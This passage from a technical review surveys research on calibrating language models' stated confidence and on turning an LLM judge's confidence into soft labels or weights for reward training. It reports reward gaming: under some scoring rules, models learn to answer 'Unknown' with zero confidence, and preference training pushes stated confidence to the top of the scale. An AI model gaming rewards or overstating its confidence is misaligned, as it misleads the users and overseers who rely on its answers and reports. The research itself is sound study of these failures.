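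Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair. Xie and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model whose training ended with GRPO, show what this can look like. They sorted the model's answers to each task into ten equal groups by confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, while accuracy in those nine rose from 65% to 99.7%. Confidence still ranked these groups by accuracy, but only in the digits after the third decimal place, so a pipeline that rounds probabilities to three places would lose the ranking.

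The problem was different on TriviaQA, where the model judged its own answers with a yes-or-no question, much like P(True). Its average confidence was 0.23 in a group with 24% accuracy and 0.98 in the next group, which had 34% accuracy, so a confidence of 0.5 corresponded to roughly 30% accuracy. Raising the temperature pulls confidences near 0 and 1 towards 0.5 but leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct this. Also adding a constant to the log-odds could correct it.

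Neither correction changes the order of yes-or-no confidences, so neither can improve AUROC. Both work on token probabilities and do not correct a confidence that the model writes out as a number.

### Reward models that favor confident answers

The reward model can also distort stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference training, asking them to rate their confidence in answers to commonsense questions from 0 to 10. The ratings varied before this training, but afterward most were near the top of the scale.

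To look for a cause, the researchers took pairs of good and bad answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. They gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and one with a random confidence from 0 to 3. The models clearly favored the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. When the bad answer had the high confidence and the good answer had the low one, the models chose the bad answer much more often than without the numbers.

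An experiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, partially supports the idea that this bias causes overconfidence. Adding requests for a confidence score to some of the training prompts exposed the policy to the reward model's bias. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.18 to 0.27 when the model reasoned in writing. For Mistral 7B, the ECE rose only from 0.19 to 0.21, and it fell slightly on most of the other datasets. Ordinary RLHF prompts rarely ask for a confidence score, so in most models the bias would have to act through something broader, such as a preference for confident wording.

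Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which needs new human labels. PPO-M retrains the reward model. For each preferred answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, it creates one copy with a high confidence $h$ and one with a low confidence $l$, and minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\big(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term raises the score of high confidence on good answers, and the second raises the score of low confidence on bad ones.

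PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer to get $\hat r$, and compares $\hat r$ with a running average of recent rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the adjustment is

$$\gamma = 0.5\,|\hat r|\,(s - 0.5)$$

PPO-C adds $\gamma$ to an answer's score if the score is at or above the running average and subtracts it otherwise. An answer with a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.9 has $\gamma = 0.4$, so its reward is 2.4 if the running average is 1 and 1.6 if the average is 3. With an average of 3, a confidence of 0.2 would have given a reward of 2.3.

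With Mistral 7B and written reasoning, the two methods compared with ordinary PPO as follows:

- **GSM8K:** PPO-M lowered the ECE from 0.41 to 0.34, and PPO-C lowered it to 0.37.
- **SciQ, a set of science questions:** PPO-M lowered it from 0.11 to 0.04, and PPO-C to 0.10.
- **CommonsenseQA:** PPO-M lowered it from 0.19 to 0.12, and PPO-C to 0.18.

Accuracy and scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, stayed about the same or rose. The AUROCs remained low, between 0.53 and 0.66, so the confidences were still a poor way to tell wrong answers from right ones.

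A flaw in PPO-C's formula may limit the method. If an answer has a probability $p$ of scoring above average, the expected adjustment is $0.5\,|\hat r|\,(s-0.5)(2p-1)$. This is linear in the confidence $s$, so whenever $p$ is above 0.5, a confidence of 1 earns the most reward. PPO-M has a similar flaw because its training pairs contain only high and low confidence scores. Both methods reward high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, but neither gives a model an incentive to report 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time.

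### Retraining on correct answers

If imitation calibrates a model and rewards distort its confidence, a final round of imitation might restore its calibration. Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B. They trained three copies on the same seven tasks, including BoolQ, GSM8K and TriviaQA, and on examples of judging answers as right or wrong. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning (imitating correct examples), another with GRPO, and the third with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

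| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly the best, improving both ranking and calibration. GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE slightly, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, although the abstract says that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and a confidence that is nearly always 1. The released model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment shows that more GRPO doesn't repair calibration, but not that GRPO caused the miscalibration. PPO appears only in the theoretical argument.

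For the math and trivia questions, the researchers trained the model to imitate its own correct answers. Training on the solutions that come with GSM8K, whose style differs from the model's, lowered accuracy on that task from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

The repair made confidence cut-offs usable. In one test, the model answered trivia questions, and looked up documents only when its confidence was below a cut-off. As the cut-off rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that triggered a search rose from 25% to 31% for the released model and from 2% to 84% for the fine-tuned one. With the released model, it would have been hard to find a cut-off that selected half of the answers for checking.

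All the test questions came from the same seven datasets as the training examples, so the results don't show whether the repaired confidence would stay calibrated on a new task.

### Adding a penalty for miscalibration to the reward

Reinforcement learning can reward calibrated confidence as well as correct answers. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), Damani and colleagues have the model reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, so a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$.

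If the answer has a true probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows both incentives. For any answer, the best confidence is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 0.8 probability of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a probability of 0.5 earns 0.25. Stating 0.9 for the second answer would cut its expected reward to 0.09.

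RLCR still rewards guessing, since even an answer with a 5% chance of being right gets a reward slightly above zero on average. But the model now also states its 5% confidence, which a filter can use.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with several ways of getting confidence estimates from the model they had trained on the right-or-wrong reward. For the HotpotQA test, they removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so some questions were much harder than others.

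| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Same model, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Same model, plus a second model trained to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

RLCR had the best calibration but lost about one point of accuracy. Token probabilities gave the best ranking and required no extra computation, so someone who only wanted to drop the least certain answers on this task could have skipped the special training.

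RLCR's results were less favorable on math. Its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward, but a separate correctness model also reached 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR ranked answers as well as the correctness model when the model it trained first imitated 500 written analyses of uncertainty, most likely because these gave it better examples of what to look for.

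The reward accounts for more of the improvement than the written analysis. On HotpotQA, RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens as RLCR with it. Asking the ordinary model to write the analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training for different tolerances of error

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same reward from a different starting point in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a model to answer only when its probability $p$ of being right is above a threshold $t$ chosen by the user. Their first version put $t$ in the prompt and gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.8$, for example, a wrong answer scores $-4$, so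 four right answers offset one error.

The incentive was correct, but the trained model hardly changed its behavior in response to the threshold. It refused too often at $t = 0$, where it should always have answered, and still gave wrong answers at $t = 1$.

The second version has the model state a confidence $q$, and a program withholds the answer if $q$ is below $t$. The reward is an average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep it bounded, Wu and colleagues rescale the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for withholding. A right answer then earns

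$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and the same calculation for a wrong answer gives $-q^2$. These are exactly the rewards in RLCR. Training with a Brier penalty therefore amounts to preparing a model for users whose tolerance for error could be anything, with every threshold equally likely.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Training with the Brier reward gave an AUROC of 0.90 and a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.79 and 0.56 for ordinary PPO. Accuracy was 39.5% with the Brier reward and 36.1% without it, a difference of about three problems. A variant with a logarithmic reward, which comes from giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, had about the same calibration error but a lower AUROC, 0.85. Wu and colleagues trained that variant with GRPO instead of PPO, so the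 algorithm may account for some of the difference.

Ordinary PPO already contains another source of confidence. During training, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, this prediction is an estimate of the probability of success. The critic's prediction at the last token had an AUROC of 0.88 and the lowest calibration error of all, 0.06. Many pipelines discard the critic after training, although it could be used to estimate confidence on similar tasks.

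The critic did not help find the faulty step in a solution, because its prediction fell when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier error that caused it. Wu and colleagues had the model rate its confidence in each step and applied the Brier reward to the lowest rating, so training needed only the correctness of the final answer. Measured against GPT-5's checks of the individual steps, the ratings' AUROC rose from 0.62 before training to 0.79 after.

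Wu and colleagues also note that no reward of this kind guarantees that confidence will separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Filtering within GRPO groups requires that separation.

### Scoring rules that reward wrong answers

The Brier penalty works in RLCR partly because of its size. For a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct, the penalty has an expected value of $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1. Without the reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer given with confidence 0 would therefore score as well as a correct answer given with confidence 1, and it is much easier to produce.

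In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when a confidence reward also favors better answers. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. Suppose a model is honest, so the confidence it reports is its probability $p$ of being right. Under any proper scoring rule, its expected reward then changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, the reward always favors better answers as long as a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence.

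RLCR only just meets this condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at $q = 0$. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model earns $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up on those questions. With a full, unbounded logarithmic penalty, it does better by giving up whenever $p$ is below about 0.65.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with each type of reward. The table shows the model's accuracy on the standard HotpotQA, and on the medium-difficulty questions from two math datasets and from a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

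| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, missing paragraphs | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 65.7% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 64.7% |
| Correctness + double Brier score | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + log score at 19% weight | 74.3% | 40.6% | 42.0% | 65.4% |
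| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% | 65.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 74.6% | 22.6% | 40.0% | 64.4% |

Used on their own, the two scores destroyed the model's accuracy. In such cases, the model could end up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The harm from Double Brier is harder to detect because it depends on the test. None was visible on BigMath or the standard HotpotQA, but the model lost nearly half of its correct answers when paragraphs were missing and all of them on DeepMath.

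A log score can work if its weight is small enough. At 19% of full weight, giving up increases the expected reward only when the probability of being right is below about 1.3%, and the model's accuracy stayed close to what it was when training rewarded correctness alone.

The hybrid in the last row meets the theoretical condition, yet it lost more than a third of its accuracy on DeepMath. The condition removes the incentive to give wrong answers but doesn't ensure that training goes well.

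Some of the rules that meet this condition punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues found that the trained models generally leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as the theory predicts. A rule that punishes overconfidence more may suit someone who would rather discard a good judgement than train on a bad one.

The training algorithm can also distort confidence, even when the scoring rule is good. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO made models highly overconfident about uncertain outcomes, even with a proper log score, while PPO and a related method called RLOO left them well calibrated. It attributes the overconfidence to the step in which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

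Consider a judge that learns to predict whether people prefer answer A to answer B, when 80% of them do. GRPO samples several predictions for one comparison, but the data contain only one person's choice, so every prediction in the group faces the same outcome. A prediction that is higher than the others by a small amount $\delta$ gains about $\delta/q$ if the person chose A and loses about $\delta/(1-q)$ otherwise. On average, the push towards higher predictions is

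$$0.8\,\frac{\delta}{q} - 0.2\,\frac{\delta}{1-q}$$

which is zero at $q = 0.8$, as it should be. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. The push becomes proportional to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at every value of $q$, so the prediction keeps rising towards 1. Leaving out the division avoids this, and Tan and colleagues did so in their experiments.

### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

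A judge will face questions unlike those in its calibration training, so results on other tasks matter more for a filter than those above. Damani and colleagues tested calibration on other tasks, as did Wu and colleagues. The main results of Tan and colleagues come from the datasets used in training, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. Each pair of figures in the table gives the value for the original model, then for the model trained with a Brier reward.

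| Training data | Test data | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | Six other datasets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Math (Damani and colleagues) | Five other datasets | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Math (Wu and colleagues) | SimpleQA | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |

Calibration error fell by almost half in every case, and the ranking improved too. The right-or-wrong reward raised calibration error on the other datasets to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and to 0.49 after training on math. RLCR also transferred better than the two separate correctness models. After training on HotpotQA, the better-calibrated one had an error of 0.24 and an AUROC of only 0.58 on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLCR model may benefit from reasoning about uncertainty in writing, or from having to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers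 improve.

The remaining errors are large, at 21 percentage points or more. When the RLCR model gave several different answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should if only one can be right. On the other datasets, the sum was often above 1.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, show that a relative improvement can be misleading. Wu and colleagues call calibration a "meta-skill" that transfers even where a model lacks knowledge. Their model got about 6% of these questions right, but its calibration error of 0.46 suggests that its average confidence was still around 50%. Its Brier score was 0.34 (lower is better), while reporting 6% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.05. The model had learned something about which answers were more likely to be right, but its confidence was far too high to use as a probability.

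Training that improves calibration can also weaken other abilities. After math training, the version of RLCR that first imitated written analyses had the lowest calibration error on new tasks, 0.18. But its accuracy on those tasks was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the original model and 50.9% for RLCR without the imitation step.

All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and trained their confidence in their own answers. A judge would need the same kind of training on verdicts checked by a trusted source. On unfamiliar topics, its confidence may still track its own consistency more than its accuracy, as Yax and colleagues found with trained probes. For a new task, the improvement in ranking is more useful than the improvement in scale, because a small set of labelled examples can correct the scale afterwards.

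## Turning a judge's confidence into soft preference labels

The most direct way to train on a judge's confidence is to use it as the label. When a judge compares two answers, a hard label records only which one it preferred, as 1 or 0. A soft label records the judge's probability that the first answer is better, such as 0.7, and the reward model learns to reproduce it. Anthropic used soft labels in the December 2022 paper that introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

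### The labels in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmlessness. A model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. A judge then read the conversation, one of 16 written principles chosen at random, and the two answers, listed as options (A) and (B). One principle was to pick the less harmful answer, the one a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give.

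As with P(True), a program read the probabilities of the two option letters and divided each by their sum to get the labels. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the alternative, a single sampled verdict, as a one-bit version of the distribution that loses most of the information needed for ranking. The reward model learned from these soft labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

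Bai and colleagues expected the labels to be fairly well calibrated because they came from multiple-choice questions, citing Kadavath and colleagues' results on such questions. Like the models in those tests, the judge had been trained only to predict text. Bai and colleagues checked the calibration by comparing the judge's probabilities with their own rankings of answers to a set of test conversations, and found it reasonable. The check doesn't show how well the probabilities match other people's views, or how well calibrated they are on the training prompts.

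*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that different judge models can produce different labels from the same constitution. Two judges could each give 0.9 to opposite answers, and neither soft label would show the disagreement.

### From a label to a difference in score

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of $d = r_A - r_B$ gives answer A a win probability of $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. With a soft label $p$ for answer A, the usual cross-entropy loss is

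$$L = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is smallest when the win probability equals the label. The score difference is then

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table shows this difference for several labels. The last column gives the size of the derivative when the two answers start with equal scores, which measures how strongly the label affects the scores at first.

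| Label for answer A | Score difference that fits it | Initial pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.49 |
| 1 (hard label) | No finite value | 0.50 |

A label of 0.99 at first pushes the two scores apart about five times as hard as a label of 0.6, and the gap it leads to is more than eleven times as large. With a hard label, the push never quite reaches zero, so the scores keep moving apart until training stops or other comparisons hold them back. A label of 0.5 pulls the two scores together if they differ, so using it is not the same as dropping the comparison.

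The harm from an overconfident label depends heavily on the other comparisons in the training data. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs that look alike to the reward model and picks the better answer in eight of them. With hard labels, the best fit is a win probability of 0.8, or a reward difference of 1.386, so the reward model recovers the judge's error rate without soft labels. Labels of 0.99 and 0.01 give nearly the same difference, 1.349. Overconfident labels therefore do the most harm when the reward model can fit a wrong label separately from similar pairs, or when the judge makes the same error on every similar pair. Soft labels can't correct a repeated error if the judge is confident each time.

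The size of the score difference $d$ between two answers also affects the policy. With the usual penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the original model, the best policy multiplies the original ratio of the answers' probabilities by $e^{d/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the answers start out equally likely, a difference of 0.405 makes the higher-scoring answer 1.5 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 4.595 makes it 99 times as likely. Standard GRPO, however, divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor has no effect.

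### Hard, soft and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones when the judge answered without written reasoning. They suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated.

The researchers also tried a judge that reasoned step by step before choosing. They used a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, since it wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually stated the preferred option, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. The researchers therefore clamped the labels, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20–80% improved results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for their main results. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

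The paper compares these labels only qualitatively. It reports that its labeling strategies seemed to improve the quality and diversity of responses, but it gives no scores for hard labels, unclamped labels or the 20–80% range. Crowdworkers did rate the finished systems, and the one with reasoning and clamped labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one with soft labels and no reasoning. But the two systems also used different judges, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of clamping.

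As the table above shows, clamping to 40–60% prevents any single judgement from pushing two scores more than 0.405 apart, however certain the judge was. In the example with ten similar pairs, the difference falls from about 1.35 to 0.24, but the better answer still scores higher.

Clamping discards most of the information about which comparisons the judge was more certain of, since 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.6. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature would limit the labels while preserving their order. A temperature of 11.3, for example, turns 0.99 into 0.60 and 0.8 into 0.53. Clamping may have lost little in Constitutional AI, because the judge's reasoning had already pushed most probabilities close to 0 or 1. Clamping those probabilities produces labels of 0.4 and 0.6, which record only which response the judge preferred, as hard labels do, but have a weaker effect on training.

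Clamped labels are also no longer calibrated. If a judge is right 78% of the time and we know nothing else about its verdicts, the calibrated label is 0.78, not 0.6, so it is a little surprising that the narrower range worked better. One possible reason is that the same reward model also learned from human comparisons for helpfulness, and weaker harmlessness labels gave those comparisons more influence. That would fit the paper's observation that models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

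### Answer order and written reasoning

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google also trained reward models on a judge's normalized probabilities in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results. The smallest of their three judges chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, both answers average 0.5, which is the right label when the preference depends only on position.

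People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the reward model learned from human labels, so soft labels from a judge can work well. Lee and colleagues did not train a version with hard labels, however, so we can't tell how much the softness contributed.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's single most probable verdict (a hard verdict) with the average of its possible verdicts, weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning, averaging raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. They did not test a policy trained on these judgements.

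Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the average picked the right answer in 72% of these. Since a tie counts as half right, this accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. For Llama, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points. When GPT-4o named the better answer directly, which leaves fewer ties, the average raised accuracy only from 89.7% to 90.5%. So for direct comparisons, the main reason to use soft labels is to vary how much each pair influences training, and getting more verdicts right is a smaller reason.

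Written reasoning removes much of the information that a soft label is supposed to carry. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. But leaving out the reasoning can make a judge less accurate. Llama's accuracy in direct comparisons fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, even with averaging.

The problem is worse with newer judges. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write its analysis and verdict in JSON. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdicts had a token probability above 0.999. A label of 0.999 corresponds to a score difference of 6.9, so it behaves much like a hard label. Many developers can't see the probabilities. As of March 2026, Anthropic provided none for Claude, and OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models whenever reasoning was on.

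### Averaging several reasoned verdicts

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two alternatives to token probabilities: averaging repeated verdicts and asking the judge for a number.

Early results on averaging are mixed. Bai and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities from five chains of reasoning made the judge slightly more accurate. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with larger drops at higher temperatures. The single verdict they used for comparison was generated at temperature 0, so the drop may come from worse reasoning at higher temperatures rather than from averaging. They also measured only which answer the label favored, and an average can be a better probability estimate even if it favors the right answer less often.

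In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, rerunning a judge on the same input at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6–9% of the verdicts. A rate of 8% could mean that 16% of the verdicts are coin flips and the rest never change, or that every verdict has about a 4% chance of differing from the judge's usual verdict on that input. Averaging repeated verdicts would distinguish these cases, and would help most in the first. *OSReward* recommends soft labels for this reason but leaves testing them to future work. It also finds that different judges tend to make the same errors, so adding more judges to the average does not replace using a better judge.

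Averaging also produces hard labels whenever the votes are unanimous. Adding one imaginary vote for each answer prevents this. Ten votes out of ten then become 11/12, or 0.92, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.4.

The share of votes may not be a good probability. Soft labels can also come from people. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the label is the share of annotators who preferred an answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested how well a judge can predict such a share. Since few datasets have enough annotators per question, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash play ten randomly chosen personas for each of 1,000 test comparisons. The table shows the mean squared error between each soft label and the share of personas that preferred an answer, followed by the ECE.

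| Source of the soft label | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 reasoned verdicts | 0.125, 0.140 | 0.192, 0.217 |
| Share of 30 reasoned verdicts | 0.122, 0.137 | 0.184, 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116, 0.129 | 0.178, 0.210 |
| Token probabilities with a fitted temperature | 0.084, 0.083 | 0.117, 0.153 |
| Probability stated after reasoning | 0.107, 0.087 | 0.157, 0.169 |
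| Stated probability after training with a Brier reward | 0.076, 0.088 | 0.089, 0.102 |

Tripling the number of verdicts barely helped, so a shortage of votes was not the main problem. Asking the judge for a probability after its reasoning gave better labels than 30 votes, with a small fraction of the computation. For Gemma, fitting a single temperature improved calibration about as well as the special training did. But training also raised Gemma's agreement with the majority of personas to 87%, compared with 81% for its token probabilities. A temperature can't do this because it doesn't change which answer a judge favors.

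Training on the Brier score alone ruined accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiments but not here, because a judge's output can't change the preference it is predicting. However, the training labels also came from Gemini, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular preferences. For comparisons labelled by people, Li and colleagues report how often the trained judges agreed with the majority, but not how well calibrated the judges were.

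Results with human preferences vary just as much. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the share of ten reasoned verdicts had an ECE of 0.065 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.22 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, and 0.31 for a smaller Llama judge fine-tuned for judging. A developer who switches judges would therefore have to recheck the calibration of the votes.

### Labels from the judge's activations or reasoning

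*Calibrating LLM Judges* proposes a linear probe that uses the judge's activations at the last token to predict whether its verdict is right. The probe reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.047 for the larger Llama judge and 0.066 for the smaller one. For Qwen, its ECE was 0.077, slightly worse than that of voting. It also used about a tenth of the computation. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, the probes were underconfident, with calibration errors of 0.07 to 0.19. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in a soft label because it reduces the influence of good judgements rather than increasing that of bad ones.

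A probe of this kind estimates the probability $c$ that the verdict is correct, so the label for answer A is $c$ if the judge chose A and $1-c$ if it chose B. If $c$ is below 0.5, the label favors the answer the judge rejected.

For commercial models that hide their activations, *VERDI* estimates a judge's confidence from its written reasoning. The judge splits an answer into claims and checks each one against a source document. A program then measures how many of the judge's steps agree with its verdict, how one-sided the results for the claims are, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. A small statistical model, fitted to labelled verdicts, combines these measurements and a few simpler features into a probability. On the three public datasets, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 for the token probabilities. The method needs no further calls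 to the judge, but it suits factual checks much better than matters of style, and its AUROC was only 0.46 on a test for exaggerated promises.

Even a judge with calibrated scores can be a poor training signal. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that reasons about two answers, gives each a calibrated helpfulness score and ranks them. After the policy was trained against this judge, the share of its outputs in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% on tasks that called for English, and it often copied the Indian-language text it had been given. The developers had compared the judge only with labels from other models, not with human preferences in Indian languages.

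## Weighting training updates by confidence

A soft label lets a judge's confidence affect the reward model. A training pipeline can also apply that confidence directly to the policy, by multiplying each update by a weight $w$:

$$\Delta\theta \propto w\,\Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A weight of 1 gives a judgement full influence, a weight of 0 drops it, and a weight in between gives it partial influence. The benefit of weighting depends on how much the judge's error rate differs between its confident and uncertain judgements.

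### When it pays to trust some judgements less

Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct, and the judge flips each right-or-wrong reward with probability $e$, whatever the answer contains. Correct answers then earn $1-e$ on average and incorrect ones earn $e$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

$$g = 1 - 2e$$

If the judge makes one kind of error more often than the other, the gap is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of GRPO, accuracy rises if this gap is positive, drifts if it is zero, and falls if it is negative.

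The gap determines how much data the policy needs. Half of the rewards are 1 at any error rate, so judging errors don't make a single reward noisier, but they do weaken its average push in the right direction. Averaging over $n$ judgements reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a judge with a gap of $g$ needs $1/g^2$ times as many judgements as a perfect judge. We can therefore measure the useful signal as the share of the data times the square of the gap. With $e = 0.2$ throughout, the gap is 0.6 and the signal is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so 1,000 judgements provide about as much signal as 360 from a perfect judge.

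With a weight on each judgement, the signal becomes

$$S = \frac{\big(\text{average of } w g\big)^2}{\text{average of } w^2}$$

This is largest when the weights are proportional to the gaps, in which case it equals the average of $g^2$. The table applies the formula to two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time overall. Each judge's confidence splits its verdicts into two halves with different error rates.

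| | Error rates of 5% and 35% | Error rates of 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements weighted equally | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Only the confident half | 0.405 | 0.32 |
| Each half weighted by its gap | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Dropping the doubtful half of the judgements raises the signal with the first judge, despite halving the data, but lowers it with the second, because verdicts that are right 70% of the time are still informative. Dropping half of the judgements raises the signal only if their gap is less than about 41% of the gap in the other half.

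Weighting by the gap can't lower the signal in this model. The improvement over equal weights is the variance of the gap, which is 0.09 for the first judge and 0.04 for the second. If confidence doesn't separate good verdicts from bad ones, the variance is zero and weighting gives no improvement.

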